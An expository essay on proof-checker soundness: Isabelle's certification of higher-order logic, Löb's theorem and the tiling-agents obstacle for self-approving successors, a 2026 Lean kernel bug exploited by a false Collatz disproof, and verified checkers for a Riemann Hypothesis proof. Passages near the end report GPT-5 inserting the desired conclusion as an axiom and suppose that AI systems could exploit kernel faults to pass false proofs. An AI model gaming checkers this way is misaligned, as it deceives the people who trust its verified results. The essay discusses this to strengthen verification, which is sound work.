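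This is enough for the deontic reasoners built with LogiKEy, whose embedded logics do not assume infinitely many individuals. However, the theorem covers only the core of the logic. It leaves out the operator that picks an arbitrary object with a given property, Isabelle's type variables, and its mechanisms for introducing definitions, for which other researchers have proved separate consistency results.

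Isabelle/HOL has its own axiom of infinity and uses infinite types to reason about derivations of any length. A logic with the axiom therefore certifies one without it, and no logic has proved its own consistency.

### What the axiom of infinity costs

The axiom of infinity in Benzmüller and Kirchner's copy is a single formula:

∃*F*. (∀*X Y*. *F X* = *F Y* → *X* = *Y*) ∧ (∃*C*. ∀*Z*. *F Z* ≠ *C*).

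Under the axiom of infinity, some function maps different individuals to different individuals but leaves at least one individual out of its results. Adding 1 is such a function on the natural numbers, because different numbers have different successors and 0 is not the successor of any number. No finite set has such a function. For example, if a function maps ten individuals to ten different results among those same ten, every individual is a result. The axiom is therefore false in every finite model, including the one with a single individual.

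An infinite model would solve the problem, but Isabelle cannot supply a suitable one. The copy needs a domain for the numbers, another for sets of numbers, another for sets of those sets, and so on. Isabelle has a type for each level, but a formalized model has to fit all the levels into one type, and Isabelle cannot prove that any of its types is large enough. Smaller models, called Henkin models, leave out some of the functions, but the standard way to construct one that satisfies the axiom assumes that the axiom is consistent.

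Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. With the axiom of infinity and an axiom of choice, the copy is strong enough to reproduce the core of Isabelle/HOL. If Isabelle proved this copy consistent, it would in effect have proved its own core consistent, so the theorem rules out even a cleverer construction. Benzmüller and Kirchner make this argument on paper, not in Isabelle, and they make no such claim for infinity without choice.

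They therefore add to Isabelle the assumption that a large enough universe of objects exists. Seven conditions describe this universe, one of which is that if a collection is small, so is the collection of all its small subcollections. Paulson's formalization of set theory in Isabelle satisfies all seven, and with it Isabelle proves the copy consistent with both infinity and choice. The assumption is modest by the standards of set theory, because every domain in the model can be built from the natural numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times.

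Isabelle doesn't need the stronger assumption to allow for infinitely many individuals. The sentences "there are at least two individuals", "there are at least three individuals", and so on together force the domain to be infinite. Any derivation uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough finite model makes those true, so plain Isabelle proves that the whole list is consistent. The list does not imply the axiom of infinity, because a Henkin model may have infinitely many individuals but lack the function *F*. This argument for consistency fails for a single sentence that has no finite model.

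In 2006, John Harrison also proved a weaker and a stronger result for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a closely related logic. Working in ordinary HOL Light, he proved the kernel sound without the axiom of infinity. To prove it sound with the axiom, he added an assumption about a very large type to HOL Light. Kumar, Arthan, Myreen and Owens extended the soundness result to definitions and stated the set-theoretic assumption in the theorem itself. Benzmüller and Kirchner add a completeness theorem, which shows that the rules derive exactly the statements true in all Henkin models.

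None of these proofs would reassure someone who suspects that higher-order logic is inconsistent. If it were inconsistent, Isabelle could prove every statement, including that the copy is consistent. The proofs can catch smaller mistakes, such as the faulty substitution rules that Barwise remembered from textbooks, because a soundness proof fails at the faulty rule. They also reduce trust in a family of proof assistants to trust in a fragment of set theory that most mathematicians already accept.

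Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted some of the Isabelle proof scripts for this work, and Benzmüller and Kirchner revised them. Isabelle's kernel checked every step, so the theorems do not depend on Claude's reliability.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own consistency. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result about what a theory can prove about its own reliability. Let *S* be a theory that includes arithmetic, and let □A now mean "*S* proves A". The formula □A → A, which was axiom T when the box meant knowledge, then means "if *S* proves A, then A is true". Löb's theorem is:

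If *S* proves □A → A, then *S* proves A.

The theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps.

1. Suppose that *S* proves □A → A.
2. Add ¬A to *S* as a new axiom. The extended theory proves ¬□A, which means that *S* does not prove A.
3. If *S* does not prove A, the extended theory is consistent, because any contradiction from ¬A would amount to a proof of A in *S*. The extended theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves its own consistency.
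4. By Gödel's theorem, the extended theory is inconsistent. So ¬A leads to a contradiction in *S*, and *S* proves A.

If A is 0 = 1, the formula □A → A amounts to "*S* is consistent", and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's.

*S* may be reliable, meaning that □A → A is true for every A, but it can prove □A → A only for statements A that it already proves.

### An agent that approves its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, applied the theorem to an agent that considers building a successor or rewriting its own code. Suppose the agent performs an action only if it has a proof in *S* that the action is safe. The agent can't predict what its successor will do, because the successor will be better at finding proofs, but it knows that the successor follows the same rule. This seems to be all the agent needs.

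1. If the successor performs action *a*, then *S* proves that *a* is safe.
2. If *S* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor performs *a*, then *a* is safe.

Line 1 describes the successor's program. Line 2 has the form □A → A, where A is "*a* is safe". By Löb's theorem, *S* can prove line 2 for a given action only if it already proves that the action is safe. If it proved line 2 for all actions, it would prove that all actions are safe, including cutting the power to a hospital. And if it proved □A → A for every statement, it would prove 0 = 1, and from that every other statement.

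So an agent with a consistent theory cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This is awkward, because a successor with the same standards ought to be the easiest to approve.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker theory. The theories can form a sequence that starts with *S*₀, where each *S*ₙ₊₁ contains *S*ₙ and the axioms "if *S*ₙ proves A, then A" for every A. An agent that reasons in *S*₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in *S*₂, which can approve one that uses *S*₁. An agent that uses *S*₀ can't approve a successor this way. Starting with a larger number allows more generations, but still only finitely many. Indexing the theories by infinite ordinals doesn't remove this limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Benzmüller and Kirchner's second result, in which a stronger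 theory certifies a weaker one, likewise takes a single step down.

One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's techniques, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and the following axiom for every formula φ, where □ refers to proofs in this same theory:

(κ > 0 ∧ □φ(κ)) → φ(κ − 1).

If κ > 0 and the theory proves something about κ, the axioms let the agent conclude that it is true of κ − 1. The axioms are true when κ is 0, because the condition κ > 0 is then false. If they are true when κ is *n*, all the theorems are true for *n*, so the axioms are true when κ is *n* + 1. They are therefore true for every whole number, and the theory is consistent.

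Let φ(κ) be "no harm occurs during the next κ steps", and suppose that the successor acts only if it can prove φ(κ) about its own future. The agent can conclude that the successor will cause no harm for κ − 1 steps. The agent's own harmless step brings the total to κ. Since the theorem holds whatever number κ is, no harm ever occurs.

This method restricts the goals an agent can have. A ban on harm can be divided into steps, but a goal such as "the parcel will arrive" does not include κ. If the successor can prove that the parcel will arrive, the agent can conclude only that it will arrive if κ is greater than 0. An agent one generation earlier could conclude only that it will arrive if κ is greater than 1. The designers therefore have to fix in advance how many successors may handle the parcel.

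A limit on the length of proofs also avoids the obstacle. For any statement A and any number *N*, *S* proves "if A has a proof of at most *N* symbols, then A". If such a proof exists, *S* proves A, and if none exists, *S* can prove that by checking the finitely many candidates. An agent could therefore approve a successor that acts only on proofs of up to a million symbols. But the agent would need a shorter argument than checking every candidate, because there are astronomically many, and it would have to choose the limit before knowing how long the successor's proofs need to be.

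Alternatively, the agent can give up certainty. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a coherent assignment of probabilities can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. If it gives a sentence A a probability strictly between two rational numbers, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that A's probability lies between them. But their proof shows only that such an assignment exists, not how to compute it.

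The most practical method is to check the successor's proofs one at a time. If the successor has to submit a proof before each action, the agent can check it and obtain its own proof that the action is safe, without relying on the general claim that everything *S* proves is true. However, the successor can then act no faster than the checker can check its proofs, and the checker has to stay on permanently. Proof assistants check proofs written by language models in the same way.

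No deployed AI system chooses its successor by formal proof, so the obstacle so far applies only to idealized agents. But developers of proof checkers face a similar problem in practice, because a kernel whose logic includes arithmetic cannot be used to prove that logic sound without a further assumption. Even a proof that the logic is sound does not rule out errors in the kernel's code.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

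Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6 and repeating this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

In July 2026 Lean accepted a refutation that Ramana Kumar, one of the researchers who had extended Harrison's soundness proof, produced with the help of AI. A week-old version of Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it. Lean's developers later published an account of the incident, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

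| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 21 | Bailey's checker receives a repair for a fault that Jeremy Chen had reported |
| July 25 | Kumar publishes the "disproof" |
| July 28 | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of falsehood and reports the fault in Lean's kernel |
| One hour later | Lean's developers post a repair, which Joachim Breitner reviews |
| The same day | They release the repair as version 4.32.2 |
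| August 10 | Version 4.33.0 adds further repairs and checks |

Lean users can define new types of data, such as lists and trees, and the kernel checks the definitions. The kernel omitted a type check for one unusual form of definition, so it could accept an ill-formed expression and therefore a proof of falsehood. Ordinary Lean files couldn't trigger the fault, because the part of Lean that reads them makes the missing check. The developers call it an implementation bug, not a gap in Lean's theory. Of the five conditions, the first still held but the fourth did not.

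Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but it had an unrelated fault, a missing comparison of names, and the false proof got past both programs. The two faults surfaced at about the same time. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Breitner suggested that it happened because models had become strong enough to find both faults.

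### How independent the checkers are

The usual argument for using several checkers is that they are unlikely to share a fault. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this argument for Lean, whose kernel has versions in several programming languages. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) listed the official kernel in C++, Nanoda and a second checker in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself.

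Proof checkers written in different programming languages can still share faults. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over the kernel's treatment of data types. A proof that passed both would have looked doubly confirmed, although the second check gave no protection against this fault. Nanoda handled this point in its own way, so a false proof needed a second fault to pass it too.

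Two checkers with independent faults protect less against someone looking for those faults than against accidental errors. Suppose that each checker wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, independently of the other. Both then accept one false proof in a million, but this rate applies only to false proofs that people write by accident. Someone who knows a fault in each checker can try to write a false proof that exploits both faults, as this incident showed.

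The developers concluded that independent checking still works, since fooling both Lean and Nanoda took two distinct faults, but that users need current versions of both. When they released the repair, they recommended updating Nanoda too and promised more testing and more independent checkers (Lean, 2026). Comparator, a tool they recommend for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest, had not protected users on its own.

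### How much belongs in the kernel

Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, discussed the incident in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He wrote that he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find another tomorrow. In the title, he questions Lean's design, which puts the machinery for defining data types in the kernel, where a fault can produce a false theorem.

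Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light keep the machinery for defining data types outside the kernel. When a user defines a type of trees, a separate program constructs it from simpler notions and proves its properties through the kernel. If the program has a fault, the construction may fail or produce the wrong type, but it cannot produce a theorem that the kernel has not derived. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines of code. This design makes a lot of extra work for whoever writes the separate program, because they have to build every convenience from basic principles.

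Lean and Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, have larger kernels for two reasons. They store each proof as an object that other programs can check later, and their kernels can evaluate recursive functions directly. Without direct evaluation, a proof that depends on a long calculation would have to spell out every step and could become enormous. HOL Light normally keeps the theorem and discards the proof, which makes the result harder for an independent program to check.

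Paulson's argument fits this incident well, because the missing check was in the kind of code that a smaller kernel would not contain. It is less convincing as a case against stored proofs, because Nanoda needed them to check Lean's results. A small kernel that also exports its proofs would have both advantages. Benzmüller and Kirchner mention a verified checker that Nipkow and Roßkopf built for Isabelle's underlying logical framework. It is an open engineering question whether Lean could move its data types out of the kernel without making large proofs impractical.

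### Language models that search for faults

In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. In July, such a fault came to light in Lean's kernel too.

Three days before Kumar's repository appeared, Lean (2026) fixed another soundness fault in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This fault was less serious because a hostile program could exploit it only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Comparator was unaffected.

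Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes to the kernel and related parts of the system, including the two July repairs.

| Type of change | Number |
|---|---|
| Repairs a soundness fault that also affects users of comparator | 2 |
| Repairs a soundness fault that does not affect them | 3 |
| Repairs a possible soundness fault | 1 |
| Adds checks or corrects something with no known effect on soundness | 6 |

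At least some of these faults were probably already there in March, so the search that found nothing was weak evidence that none existed and better evidence of what one model could do at the time. The seven proofs in Rocq are an equally poor basis for ranking the two systems. Once developers have repaired the faults, a thoroughly searched kernel may well be safer than one that nobody has searched.

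Other faults are outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The security company found the fault, in a low-level function for cutting up strings, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean lets a proof use a compiled program's result without the kernel repeating the calculation. This can save a lot of time, but it adds the compiler and the functions it uses to the trusted base. A reader who wants to rely only on the kernel has to check whether a proof uses compiled code.

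*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by a Lean developer, explains why these faults had become urgent. For years, people had found very few soundness faults in the kernel. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, just as AI systems began to write more and longer Lean proofs. An AI system under pressure to deliver a proof might look for a fault instead. Breitner calls this concern theoretical because he has not seen any agent try to exploit Lean's faults unless asked to.

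AI systems have easier ways to cheat than exploiting a fault in the proof checker's kernel. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 added the desired conclusion as an axiom. Comparing the files reveals this change, but a kernel fault is more dangerous because the statement and the list of axioms can look normal.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

More checkers reduce the risk, but Breitner considers a *verified* checker the real solution, and he wrote one, con-leche, in 2026. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), con-leche and a second checker, con-ron, each have a formal soundness proof relative to set theory, which guarantees that neither program accepts a false theorem. Such a proof addresses both the rules of Lean's logic and the program that applies them.

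Gödel's theorem makes a qualification such as "relative to set theory" unavoidable. Lean's logic contains the natural numbers, so no part of it resembles the single-individual copy of higher-order logic that Isabelle certified. Benzmüller and Kirchner cite a 2019 result in which Mario Carneiro constructed a set-theoretic model of Lean's theory. His construction assumes standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. This is a far stronger assumption than the universe that suffices for higher-order logic. Most set theorists consider it harmless, but a soundness theorem that depends on it still requires trust in axioms.

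The soundness proof of a verified checker must itself be checked, but this is less circular than it sounds. If a faulty kernel had wrongly accepted the soundness proof of con-leche, con-leche would lack a valid guarantee, but it would still reject a bad proof unless it also had a fault that the bad proof exploited. A false result would have to get past both programs, one of which was written together with a detailed argument for its correctness.

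The new checkers soon had a difficult job. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without breaks, would take more than six months, so nobody could referee it in the traditional way.

A day later, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other developers, written in different programming languages, had all accepted it. They checked the exported file, a passive record of the proof, so a hostile program hidden in the source code could not interfere with them.

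The evidence for Alpöge's proof is much stronger than the evidence for Kumar's "disproof", which was accepted by two programs, neither of which had a soundness proof. For the verdict on Alpöge's proof to be wrong, every checker, including the two verified ones, would need a fault, and the proof would have to exploit them all. By December the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection to which anyone can submit a checker, had 36 of them, but lean4lean showed that the number matters less than how many were designed separately.

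The checkers could confirm only that the code proves a certain formula. To establish that the formula is the Riemann Hypothesis, the communities put Mathlib's statement of it in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. It is short, it builds on definitions that many other theorems use, and mathematicians agree on what it should mean. For these reasons, it is about as easy to judge as a formal specification can be.
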